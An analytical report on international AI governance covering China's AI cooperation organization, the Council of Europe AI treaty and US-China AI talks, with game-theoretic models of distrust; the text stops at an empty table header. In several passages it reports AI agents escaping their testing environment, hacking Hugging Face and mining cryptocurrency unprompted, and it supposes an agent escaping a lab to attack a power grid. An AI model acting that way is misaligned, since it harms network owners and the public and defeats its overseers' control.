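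China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organization now had 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Ratification gives the organization a firmer legal basis than any summit declaration has, but it does not require China's developers to accept limits, because the organization's announced work includes none.

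Participants in the July discussion said the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also said it had attracted few African participants, which is hard to reconcile with the membership list, where 13 of the 37 countries are African. SESEC raises the more serious concern that most members may adopt Chinese standards along with Chinese training and equipment, whatever the council decides, because they have limited technology of their own. China could gain influence this way even if the organization never wrote a formal rule.

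The two camps overlap. Kazakhstan signed China's agreement three weeks after joining the American-led Pax Silica, and Kenya belongs both to the Chinese organization and to the network of AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States helped to found. Accepting offers from both sides makes sense for a country that needs chips, software and training, and neither side has yet asked for a commitment that conflicts with the other's.

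### Distrust of the rule-makers

In many of these disputes, governments distrust the rule-makers' motives and suspect that a rule will work against them even if everyone obeys it. This differs from the distrust described earlier, in which a government likes the rule but expects a rival to break it.

Suppose governments banned all new training runs above 10^26 operations. Countries whose companies had already trained larger models could keep using them, while latecomers could not build their own. Perfect inspections would prevent cheating but would also make that advantage permanent. To use invented numbers, suppose a latecomer values the ceiling at 3 units if the leading countries share the benefits of their models and at minus 6 if they do not. It should join only if it thinks sharing is at least two-thirds likely. Better inspections would not change that threshold.

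One precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and barred the other parties from acquiring any. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament, and all parties promised to share peaceful nuclear technology. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, an objection that better inspections could not have resolved. Almost every other country joined, so a rule that favors some states can still attract wide support if the others value what it gives them.

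The United States and China suspect each other's motives. Xiao describes Chinese suspicions that American talk of security is a pretext, while European and American observers suspect that China offers help to spread its own standards. The American objection to the UN panel was also about who should have authority, since the panel only reviews published research and so gives no country any commitments to cheat on.

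Inspections and penalties can reassure a government that fears others will cheat, but a government that fears the rule-makers will want a vote on the text, a share of the technology or a date on which the limit expires. A government may have both fears, or may cite either one because it doesn't want a limit at all. Its requests in negotiations are a better guide to its motives than its general remarks about trust, and in Geneva governments asked mainly for capacity.

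### What the Council of Europe treaty requires

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the main attempt to turn general AI principles into international law. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China took no part, and Russia had lost its membership in 2022 after invading Ukraine.

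The treaty, reprinted in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), obliges each party to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. Governments must adopt laws or other measures on matters such as privacy, discrimination and accountability. For example, if a public agency uses AI to refuse someone a benefit, that person should be able to learn enough about the decision to challenge it, and should have a way to complain. People should also know when they are dealing with an AI system.

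The treaty calls for "adequate" transparency requirements suited to the context, and each government largely decides what is adequate. Parties must also assess and reduce the risks of AI systems. They must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but they do not have to impose one.

The treaty's duties are firmest for public authorities and companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, a government must declare whether it will apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures." The United States had wanted the treaty to exclude most private companies, while the EU wanted to include them. The compromise let both sign, but it also allows a party to treat the companies that build frontier AI much as it did before.

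Three exclusions narrow the treaty further. A government need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defense. It also excludes research on unreleased systems, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would therefore normally be outside the treaty until it released the model, which is too late for a rule meant to catch dangers during training.

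A conference of the parties will oversee the treaty. Each government must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also have independent bodies at home to check compliance. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Governments that disagree about what the treaty means are supposed to negotiate, and any government can leave with about three months' notice.

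By 2026 at least 16 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe treaty. Five of those states are outside the Council of Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Georgia has signed and also joined China's organization. In mid-2026 the treaty still lacked the five ratifications it needs to take effect, so its signatories had only the limited duty not to defeat its purpose. The European Commission had proposed a year earlier, in its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), that the EU become a party. The EU's ratification would count as one of the five.

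### Was breadth worth the weaker duties?

The clause on private companies is the clearest example of negotiators weakening the treaty so that more countries would join. The EU's data protection supervisor warned in March 2024 that the draft was so general that countries would apply it differently. The concession brought a signature from the Biden administration, but the United States has not ratified the treaty. The treaty adds little for EU member states, because the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's AI Act already require more of them. This is the pattern that Downs and colleagues describe, in which governments agree to do what they would have done anyway.

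The treaty omits military AI because the Council of Europe's founding statute has kept national defense out of its work since 1949. Negotiators could not have included military AI even if every government had wanted to, so this gap, unlike some others, was not a concession.

Fear of cheating does not explain the gaps well either. A country that protects its citizens from a faulty welfare algorithm benefits whether or not its neighbors do the same, and it loses no military advantage by acting alone. Governments could have accepted strict duties of this kind without trusting one another. Many preferred flexible duties, which suggests that they wanted to keep control over their own agencies and companies.

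A vague framework can still lead to something stronger. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to do little more about the ozone layer than cooperate on research and exchange information. Two years later, before the convention had taken effect, they added the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Slow ratification therefore need not make the AI treaty fail. But a protocol on frontier AI would have to cover research that the treaty mostly leaves out, and it would need to include China.

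## American and Chinese talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The UN panel's figures above show that an agreement on frontier AI without the United States and China would cover very little of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers.

Other governments also cannot give either country what it most wants from a deal. Trump has warned that regulating AI would help China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A promise of restraint from France or Brazil would not address that concern. Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up with the United States, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

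The two governments have discussed AI several times since 2024. The first of these talks is the only official meeting known to have been entirely about AI.

### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start AI talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American team, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team.

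Both governments called the meeting constructive, but their accounts differed. The Americans said they had discussed AI safety and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. American officials had announced beforehand that they would not negotiate over export controls, which ruled out China's main request.

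There was no second round. The talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to concentrate on technical matters while the Chinese wanted a broader discussion, according to The Economist's *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Technical matters might include how laboratories test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, while a broader discussion might cover who writes the rules and who can buy chips.

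American veterans of the talks also doubted that their Chinese counterparts had authority to negotiate or were doing more than repeating prepared points. Center told The Economist that China's scripted diplomacy "does not work for a novel and fluid issue like AI." Several Chinese agencies oversee AI, which made it harder for the Americans to know whom to deal with. But these complaints come from the American side only, and a delegation has little reason to depart from its script when its main request is off limits. The American election that November would probably have interrupted the talks anyway.

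### The promise about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima on November 16, 2024. They agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. They also called for care in developing military AI.

In May, an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to make the same promise, pointing out that the United States, Britain and France had already made it. China took about six months to agree. Nobody has found a way to check such a promise, because no nuclear power would let a rival examine its command system.

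The two governments could promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches without trusting each other, because keeping the promise carries little risk. A country that leaves the decision to its president is not much weaker if its rival secretly hands the decision to a computer, unless the computer's speed would win the war. Neither government was known to want an automated launch system. The promise still allows AI to heavily influence the decision. A president with ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate might rely on an AI system's judgment that missiles were on their way.

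### Beijing, May 2026

The talks did not resume in Trump's first year back in office. When he visited Beijing on May 14 and 15, 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would discuss AI again. Lim and Kok note that the two leaders did not formalize the arrangement. According to The Next Web, Trump said afterward that AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chips were both on the agenda.

The summit produced a Board of Trade to negotiate tariffs on "non-sensitive goods." According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, this wording left AI, advanced chips and export controls outside the board's work. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that the United States had already relaxed its export controls on some AI chips, including the H200, and that China had already suspended its controls on rare earths until November.

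American officials hoped for at least one round of talks dedicated to AI before Xi's visit to Washington on September 24. The Economist reports that their priority was a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. After many delays, the governments instead added AI to the agenda of a trade meeting.

Chinese state media and commentators questioned why Washington wanted to talk. According to Asia Times (2026), they said the Trump administration feared China was gaining an advantage. They pointed to the 28 countries that had joined China's new AI organization in July, and expected Washington to tighten its controls further.

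### The September agreement

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York on September 20. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Xinhua reported that the two sides had discussed AI but did not mention Bessent's proposal.

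China accepted a version of the idea within a week. On September 25, three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, noted that the presidents had ended their summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Late that night, the White House announced the new dialogue and incident channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The table compares the fact sheet's wording, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

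| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
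| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of this; "AI" throughout |

The two versions match except for the name. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so in American documents the new term seems to mean AI in general. In May the White House had adopted one of Xi's phrases, "constructive strategic stability," according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit*. China did not adopt "super intelligence." The difference in terms could matter if officials had to decide whether a fault in an ordinary chatbot was an "SI incident."

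Neither version repeats the threshold in Bessent's proposal, a threat to national security. Nor does either oblige a government to use the channel.

The White House also sought to limit where the dialogue might lead. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

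### What happened to the dialogue and the channel

In a speech on November 10, Bessent described a fuller program than either government had announced. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no start date for the incident channel and did not explain how it would handle alerts.

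A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what a government should do after receiving an alert. They also had not announced a date for the November dialogue. China's public summary of the September agreement did not include the testing and human control that Bessent wanted to discuss. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes these gaps.

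It is unclear whether a separate session of the dialogue ever took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but the official Chinese account of their meeting does not mention such a session. The Korea Times wrote in September that the promised "exchange" probably meant the presidents' meeting. If so, the governments met their deadline without bringing their technical experts together.

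American and Chinese military officials did meet that month, when their working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Governments that distrust each other can evidently still hold working-level talks on a sensitive subject. But the military group already existed, with known members and a settled purpose, while the AI officials were starting again.

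The missing rules matter because a warning is useful only if the other side knows how to interpret it. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. To use invented numbers, Beijing at first thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the attack was deliberate. It expects Washington to report 90 percent of real accidents, but also to falsely report half of its deliberate attacks as accidents.

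When a message arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack falls from 20 percent to about 12 percent. If Beijing had expected only a tenth of deliberate attacks to come with a false message, the chance would fall to under 3 percent. In the first case, silence would raise the chance of a deliberate attack to about 56 percent, because Beijing would have expected to hear about an accident. But Beijing could draw that conclusion only if Washington reported nearly all accidents. With no duty to report and no agreed threshold, Beijing could not tell whether silence meant an attack, an accident that American officials considered minor, or one they had not yet noticed.

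Distrust could also discourage governments from using the channel, since an incident report can expose a weakness. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who is more hopeful, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires the two sides to recognize shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first. He recommended named contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures. The governments have not published most of these details.

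### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

The American claims about AI at the Shenzhen meeting come mainly from two television interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought at least "minimum guardrails" would be good but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC about the agreement on humans in military decisions.

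The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), confirms neither claim.

| Subject | American interviews | Official Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Both leaders want at least a minimum, which they did not define | No mention |
| Military decisions | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | No mention |
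| Human control of AI in general | Trump and Bessent did not report a separate agreement | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
| Working together on safety | Both leaders have a strong interest in superintelligence | Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more |

According to the Chinese account, the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, but the account presents the remarks on AI as Xi's own. In a Chinese foreign ministry account, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence," but the account does not describe any safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

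The accounts from both governments show only that the presidents discussed AI's risks and that both governments say humans should stay in control. China's silence does not mean it disagreed, and it had already accepted human control over nuclear weapons. But if China ever used an autonomous weapon in a way Washington disliked, American officials would struggle to point to a Chinese document that forbade it.

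Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the military agreement. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported.

### Trump on slowing down and on global rules

Trump's remarks in September 2026 suggested that he would accept modest arrangements with China but was unlikely to accept limits on AI. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development. Trump rejected the idea, saying "We're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins." When he agreed to the incident channel later that month, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits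 Times.

He sounded more open to guardrails in his NBC interview on November 19. But the same day he told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He did acknowledge that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management.

Trump could accept an understanding with Xi that had no effect on American companies and still oppose rules written by the United Nations. He would have more trouble reconciling a joint slowdown with his wish to preserve the American lead, because Xi would not want a slowdown that left China further behind.

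Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thought a deal would be simple, telling Fortune magazine in September, "This is like a one-page document." The two governments announced their dialogue in a single page, which was easy to write because it contained no limits. An agreement to stop either country's laboratories from training a more capable model would have to specify who stopped first, for how long and how the other side could check.

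### Washington's complaints

On September 8, 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models on a large scale. In the method, known as distillation, a developer sends many questions to a rival's model, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Developers commonly distill their own models into smaller ones, but leading American companies forbid customers to use their models to build competing models.

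Lim and Kok report that the agencies called the activity "malicious campaigns" and said it probably took place with "Chinese government awareness." That is a weaker charge than saying the government directed it. China rejected the accusation as "groundless." According to The Economist, China's commerce ministry defended distillation as normal in the industry and threatened to retaliate if the United States penalized Chinese laboratories. The two replies are consistent if Beijing means that distillation happens but is not theft.

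Two days later, Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories were sending their users' questions to its model, Claude, and saving the conversations as training data. It said some of those users worked for China's armed forces and defense companies and had entered weapons plans. If this is true, Chinese military users exposed secrets to an American company. Fear of such leaks makes governments reluctant to accept inspections.

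Distillation may affect how American officials expect China to behave, although it does not show that China would break an AI agreement, because no agreement prohibited it. It also makes a limit on training less effective, since a country could respect the limit and still improve its models by copying those of a rival that had spent far more. If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, however, their progress would also slow when American models stopped improving, which would weaken the argument that an American pause would let China get ahead.

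Washington also complains about chip smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Smuggling undermines export controls, and it also undermines a chip registry because people who hold smuggled chips have a strong reason not to declare them.

American officials are wary even of unofficial dialogues between academics and retired officials. According to The Economist, China wants more of these dialogues, but the Americans allege that it sends spies to the meetings.

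### Beijing's complaints

China's main complaint is American export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and has revised the rules repeatedly since. The Economist cites an estimate that China has about one-seventh of America's computing power. The most recent revision, on November 16, 2026, tightened the rules on computing power rented abroad, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

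Chinese officials often made easier access to chips a condition for talking about AI, but that link may be weakening. An adviser to the Chinese government told The Economist that Beijing might no longer need easier access, because Chinese laboratories had released a series of impressive models since April. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as they tried to build their own chip industry. If he is right, offering more H200s would gain Washington little in negotiations, though Beijing might still want better chips or the machines to make them.

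Amodei's essay gave some support to the Chinese suspicion that talk of AI safety is a way to preserve the American lead. He argued that global pacing would need China's cooperation, but also that the United States should slow China down by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips. He said a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. ABC News reported that the Chinese foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering" and that the state-run Global Times called the proposals a "Cold War playbook."

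Whether the suspicion is justified depends on the design of the slowdown. Suppose American developers can complete a training run of 7 × 10^26 operations in the time Chinese developers need for one of 10^26. A cap of 10^26 operations per training run in both countries would not limit China at first and would remove much of the American advantage. A freeze on new chips in both countries would preserve the seven-to-one ratio. A freeze in China alone would increase the ratio, because American companies would keep adding chips. Chinese officials could therefore favor one kind of slowdown and regard another as a trap, even if they were sure that Americans would comply with either.

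Amodei does not speak for the US government, and Trump rejected the slowdown. Chinese state media nonetheless treated the essay as part of an American strategy, much as American agencies assumed that Beijing probably knew what Chinese companies were doing. Such assumptions make it easy for either government to find evidence of the other's bad faith. But Chinese suspicion of American motives has some basis, because Trump says openly that he wants to stay ahead.

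China also sees the United States as the main source of AI danger. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, after OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped their testing environment, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control." That month, Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, wrote that "certain countries" could now use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons.

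Such fears might help the talks, since Beijing needs American cooperation to prevent a repeat. China has also had its own scares. Alibaba disclosed in 2025 that a coding agent had started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not continuously improve themselves without human involvement.

### Which failures came from distrust

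The Geneva talks would have lapsed even if each government had been certain that the other would keep its word. The Americans would still have been unwilling to discuss export controls, and China's agenda would have been no more technical. Distrust was therefore not the main reason the talks lapsed, since the two sides had not yet made any commitment that either could break.

The delays of summer 2026 look largely bureaucratic. The Americans wanted negotiators with technical knowledge and real authority, but in China several agencies shared responsibility for AI. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the Communist Party might be ready to create a "leading group" on AI, a body that centralizes decisions across agencies. That would give the Americans a clearer counterpart, but it would not make either side trust the other more. The Trump administration created a similar difficulty by sending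 its treasury secretary and its trade representative to discuss AI, which tied the subject to the timetable for tariffs and rare earths.

The link to trade also helped the AI talks. The presidents had agreed to meet several times in 2026, largely to manage their trade dispute, and these meetings gave officials deadlines for an AI announcement. But when a trade truce is about to expire, as the current one will on January 10, 2027, tariffs take up time that negotiators could spend on AI.

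American export controls on chips are hard to attribute to distrust alone. Officials restrict chips partly because they fear what China's armed forces would do with them, but a government that wanted to stay ahead in AI would restrict them even if it expected China to honor every agreement it signed. China's government cannot tell how much of the policy is meant to protect the United States and how much is meant to keep it ahead, and both motives weaken China's interest in a deal.

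Distrust of the other side's conduct most plausibly explains why the governments withhold information from each other. It would make officials reluctant to admit a dangerous accident, share test results or speak freely at a meeting with guests they suspected of spying. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects that cooperation could start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could delay even this. However, the incident channel was only about two months old when its missing details attracted attention in November, so slow staff work could explain the gaps just as well as distrust.

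These talks have not directly tested whether either government would trust the other to keep a limit on frontier AI, because neither is known to have proposed one in any of them.

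## Distrust or unwillingness: what the refusals show

If neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a limit on frontier AI, it may be because neither wants one. On this view, governments refuse limits because they expect to gain more from unrestrained AI than from any agreement, so even inspectors who could catch every violation would do little to change their position.

### When perfect inspections would not help

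In the worked example on restraint, the government valued mutual restraint at 4 and a mutual race at 2. It wanted a deal and lacked only confidence in its rival. If it instead valued racing at 5 whatever its rival did, it would refuse a deal even if inspectors were certain to catch any breach, because restraint could give it at most 4.

A government might reach such a figure by expecting to win. Suppose victory is worth 10 and defeat minus 5. A government that gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning values the race at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. Any government that puts its chances above 60 percent will prefer racing to a deal worth 4. If Washington and Beijing each put their own chances at 70 percent, at least one estimate is too high, but both governments will refuse the deal.

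This calculation leaves out the risk of catastrophe. If the race has a probability r of ending in a catastrophe worth −20 to both sides, its value to the confident government is 5.5(1 − r) − 20r, which falls below 4 once r exceeds about 6 percent. With these numbers, a government would turn down a perfectly verified limit only if it were both confident of winning and fairly unworried about catastrophe. Evidence of danger could change its mind, but better monitoring could not, because verification is already perfect.

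### What governments told the Security Council

American officials have expressed both beliefs. On September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said the United States was determined to be at the forefront of frontier AI. He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations he considered dangers to progress. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* also links the American position to a desire for technological dominance and to skepticism about large-scale risks.

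Kratsios did not say that other countries would cheat. Yoshua Bengio had raised that problem earlier in the meeting, telling the Council that countries "may not trust each other" and that agreements would therefore have to be verifiable. Kratsios thanked him but did not address the point. His speech was probably written in advance, so the omission is only weak evidence.

He was blunter in New Delhi in February 2026, where, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he described the international efforts he wanted countries to avoid as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination." If weak agreements are pointless and strong ones are unacceptable, better inspections cannot make either kind worth signing. Kratsios also said that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year, which gives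 some idea of what a limit might cost them.

Russia told the Security Council that other countries were imposing a regulatory system that was "dangerous and harmful" because a small group would decide which uses of AI were responsible. It preferred to discuss military AI in bodies such as the CCW expert group, where it has a veto. China wanted the UN to play a central role and AI to remain under human control, but called for an end to "artificially imposed technological barriers." Neither country offered to accept inspections.

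China's position is harder to describe as simple unwillingness. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official Chinese statements in favor of governing AI. In Shanghai that July, Xi said governance should be a global effort and complained about the "overstretching" of national security, as Ng and Chan (2026) report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. But China can support governance in general without giving up much. When American executives called for a slowdown two months later, China's foreign ministry dismissed the discussion as fearmongering.

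### Fear of falling behind

A government can also reject a deal that would leave it better off. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argues that states care about how much their partners gain, because a partner may later become an enemy. This is known as the problem of relative gains. Grieco writes the value of a deal to a state as:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. Suppose a limit on AI is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. If k is 2, the United States values the deal at 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 and refuses. Inspections would not change that result, but different terms could. If each side gained 4, there would be no gap, and the United States would value the deal at 4.

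Terms that both sides consider fair are hard to find when they expect different futures. Suppose the United States scores 10 on some measure of AI capability and China scores 7, and someone proposes freezing both. Without a deal, Washington expects its lead to grow from 3 to 5, while Beijing expects it to shrink to 1. Both therefore see the freeze as a loss, Washington because it would give up part of its future lead and Beijing because it could no longer catch up.

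Real forecasts differ in a similar way. Kratsios said in New Delhi that American AI services were better than their competitors in nearly every application. But a University of Hong Kong professor called Amodei's proposed slowdown an attempt to keep "a vanishing market lead" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Sharing test results might bring such forecasts closer together, but it could also encourage a side that learned it was doing better than it had thought.

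### Promises that a stronger state can break

A government may believe that its rival is honest today and still doubt that the rival will keep its word after becoming much stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains why a declining state might attack a rising one that has no plans to attack it. The declining state fears the terms it will have to accept later, and nothing would hold the rising state to a promise to be generous.

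In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell shows that bargaining can fail when power shifts so far and so fast that no payment today makes up for what the weakening side will lose. As an invented example, suppose two countries can share AI benefits worth 10 units a year for ten years. If both race, they waste some of the benefits and get 4 units a year each, or 40 in total. The leader offers the follower half of the benefits, or 50 units in total, to stop racing.

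After two years without competition, however, the leader would be so far ahead that the follower could make it hand over only 1 unit a year. Even if the leader gave away everything in the first two years, the follower could count on only 2 × 10 + 8 × 1 = 28 units. So the follower keeps racing, although both countries would do better if the leader kept its promise.

Inspectors cannot solve this problem, because the leader would break its promise openly. A limit that kept either country from pulling far ahead might solve it, since each could still retaliate in the tenth year. Promises to share the benefits of a large lead are therefore harder to believe than mutual limits on training. But the problem returns if one side could use its declared chips to exceed the limit and pull far ahead within days.

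### Obstacles at home

An AI treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the US senators voting, so 34 could block it if all 100 took part. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Some opponents doubted that monitors could detect small secret tests, an objection based on distrust. In 2012 senators voted 61 to 38 for the UN disability rights convention, five votes short of two-thirds. That treaty drew heavily on existing American law, and opponents warned mainly about sovereignty. A treaty that sent foreign inspectors into American data centers would probably attract both objections.

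American presidents can make international agreements without the Senate, but their successors can abandon these more easily than agreements the Senate has approved. If each election brought a one-in-three chance that a new president would leave an AI agreement, the agreement would have about a 30 percent chance of surviving three elections. Domestic AI policy has also changed quickly. In June 2026 Trump replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security, according to Tanner and colleagues. A foreign government that fully trusts the current president might therefore still doubt that the United States will keep an agreement.

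Companies can also resist limits. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The governor vetoed it. By September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking governments to coordinate a slowdown, but Trump refused. He telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage, and told the audience that what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said "won't stop our progress," Forlini reports.

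The Trump administration has avoided imposing binding rules on US AI developers. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system in which companies give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The administration has also resisted limits on its own use of AI. The new national security memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

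### What voters and researchers say

American voters seem more open to a treaty than their government is. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults for *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and 74 percent said the United States should work for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it. The program also found support for an international agency to regulate large AI projects in an earlier survey of 3,610 registered voters.

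Respondents to these surveys received information about the issue before giving their opinions, so the results may overstate support among people who have not thought about it. Wording also matters. Human Rights Watch (2021) cites a 2018 poll in 26 countries in which 61 percent opposed autonomous weapons and 22 percent did not. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control, and found no categorical opposition. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use.

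Americans' support for slowing AI development appears weaker when competition with China is at stake. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, but the question did not mention other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports on a Politico poll from the same month. In that poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if it meant potentially falling behind.

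The Politico question combines fear of cheating with a wish to stay ahead of China. A better test of distrust would ask the same people about a slowdown that China matched, with and without inspections. If many more supported the version with inspections, fear of cheating would explain the difference. The wish to stay ahead is not overwhelming, since *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half of Americans considered competing with China highly important, while about 80 percent said the same of keeping AI under human control.

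There is less evidence about experts. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of how much machine learning researchers trusted different institutions to shape AI in the public interest. On a four-point scale, their average rating for the UN was 1.74, compared with 1.06 among the American public. The survey is several years old, and trusting the UN is not the same as supporting a treaty. Public support does not guarantee a treaty either, since the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban even though large majorities of the public favored it.

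### Comparing the refusals

If distrust is the main obstacle, governments are likely to bargain over inspections, accept stricter limits as checking improves, and readily agree to disclosures that put little burden on them. Governments that do not want limits are likely to object to them in principle, whoever does the checking, and to decline even those disclosures.

In the nuclear test ban talks, Washington and Moscow distrusted each other, but both accepted some inspections and bargained over how many. The AI accords have produced no similar bargaining.

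| Stalled or weakened accord | Who refused or held back | Stated reason or demand | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
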